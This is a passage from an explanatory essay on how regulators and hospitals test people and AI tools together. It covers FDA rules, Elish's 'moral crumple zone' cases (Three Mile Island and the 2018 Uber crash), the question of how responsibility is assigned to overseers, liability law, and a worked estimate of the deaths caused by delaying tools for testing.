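The US medical regulator, the FDA, requires manufacturers of certain software that marks suspicious areas on medical images to show that doctors read the images better with the software than without it. This tests people and AI together, but a product could still pass on a good average even if doctors did much worse on the images that the software gets wrong.

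Some software that advises health professionals gets less scrutiny. Under a 2016 US law, it doesn't count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress in effect assumed that professionals who can check the advice will do so well enough, which the nurse experiment gives reason to doubt.

Elsewhere in the US, the rules depend on the industry. For example, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that separate regulators set safety standards for cars and for workplace robots.

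Research and military guidance often cover the performance of people and AI together more directly than these laws do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats the joint performance of operator and system, including delegation, trust and override, as a separate subject for testing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) stressed testing human-AI teams in abnormal situations that may be beyond the AI's limits. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* describes reporting guidelines that cover human factors and human-AI interaction. The guidelines set out what researchers should report about a study, but don't oblige a supplier to run one.

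### Responsibility without control

If a law requires human oversight but nobody tests whether the overseer can do the job, she may be held responsible for failures she had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The overseer absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

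Elish's first case is Three Mile Island. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level and no indicator for valves that a maintenance worker had left closed two days earlier. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault in the filters and encouraged staff to cut corners on valve tests. Even so, within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission identified systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

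Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects to treating their actions in isolation, because other people had designed the displays, set the budgets and neglected the regulations.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but they did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver fits Elish's description only in part, because she had some control over the outcome. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But Uber had some control too. It had given her the tedious job of watching a machine and seldom having to intervene, had cut the crew from two people to one, and had done too little to keep drivers attentive.

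Workers can also lose control of a decision when the software's advice reaches them through a hierarchy. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The nurse in charge told him to take her to a room immediately. Hart was then dealing with an order from a senior colleague, which is harder to question than a software flag.

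One way to judge a person's responsibility for an outcome is to ask whether she had the information, time, skill and authority to change it. A doctor who must approve 120 AI-written orders an hour has 30 seconds for each, so her signature shows that she saw the order but not that she had time to check it.

Joint tests can make these judgements fairer. For example, a test might find that 60 out of 100 nurses miss an emergency when the dashboard rates the patient as low risk, compared with 15 without the dashboard. If the hospital installs the dashboard anyway, it knows to expect such misses and can't reasonably treat the next nurse who misses an emergency this way as unusually careless. It could still hold her responsible if she had skipped the patient's checks altogether.

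This also gives suppliers and hospitals a reason to avoid testing, because a bad result would be evidence against them in court. Voluntary testing may therefore be least common where the risks are greatest, which is the best argument for making it compulsory. The law can also move some of the liability to manufacturers. A revised EU directive counts software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

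### What employers and regulators could change

Hospitals usually respond to over-reliance with training. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends teaching clinicians about AI's limitations and maintaining their core skills. It also notes that clinicians feel responsible for their patients and want to remain in control. Training helps them do so only if they have the information they need to act, because it can't supply data missing from a nurse's screen.

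Before they buy a tool, employers could ask the supplier for separate results for cases where the tool's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, and refuse an overall accuracy figure as a substitute. They could also test the tool with their own staff at normal staffing levels, including on a simulated night when it fails. Their policies could state who may switch the tool off, who will do the work while it is off, and that nobody will be punished for a reasonable override.

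Regulators could require the same separate results, and demand more evidence for systems that can act on their own or do serious harm. They could also collect reports of near misses from every site, because a fault that might occur once in ten years at one hospital would occur ten times a year across a hundred.

The strongest objection to testing first is that patients can die while they wait for a useful tool. A warning system that prevented four deaths per 1,000 stays, which is close to the raw difference in the CONCERN trial, would save 80 lives a year in a hospital group with 20,000 annual stays. Delaying it three months for testing would mean 20 more deaths.

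Testing can still be worthwhile if some tools do harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this one would instead cause 80 extra deaths a year, and nobody would notice for three years. Releasing it untested would then lead to 24 expected deaths (10% of 240). Waiting for a test that would catch the problem would lead to 18, because there is a 90% chance that the delay withholds a good tool. But if monitoring would reveal the harm within a year, releasing the tool untested would lead to only eight expected deaths, and waiting would be the worse choice. Good monitoring can therefore justify a shorter test, but a tool needs a longer one if its harm would be hard to notice.

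Developers can also start testing earlier. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* notes that testing people with machines traditionally comes late in development, when changes are difficult. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends involving testers from the beginning and evaluating continuously as the model changes. Morey, Rayo and Woods are developing software that makes test cases faster to write, and a guide to simpler analyses. The FDA already lets manufacturers get certain future changes to a device approved in advance, so not every update needs a new review.

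A hospital can avoid some of the delay by introducing the tool in half of its wards, chosen at random, as the CONCERN trial did with hospital units. Patients on those wards benefit immediately if the tool works, and the other wards provide the comparison. This approach suits a tool that only gives advice and has already done well in simulation. If an agent can order drugs, any mistake that staff fail to stop could harm patients on the first wards, so the hospital should first confirm in a simulator that staff can stop such mistakes.
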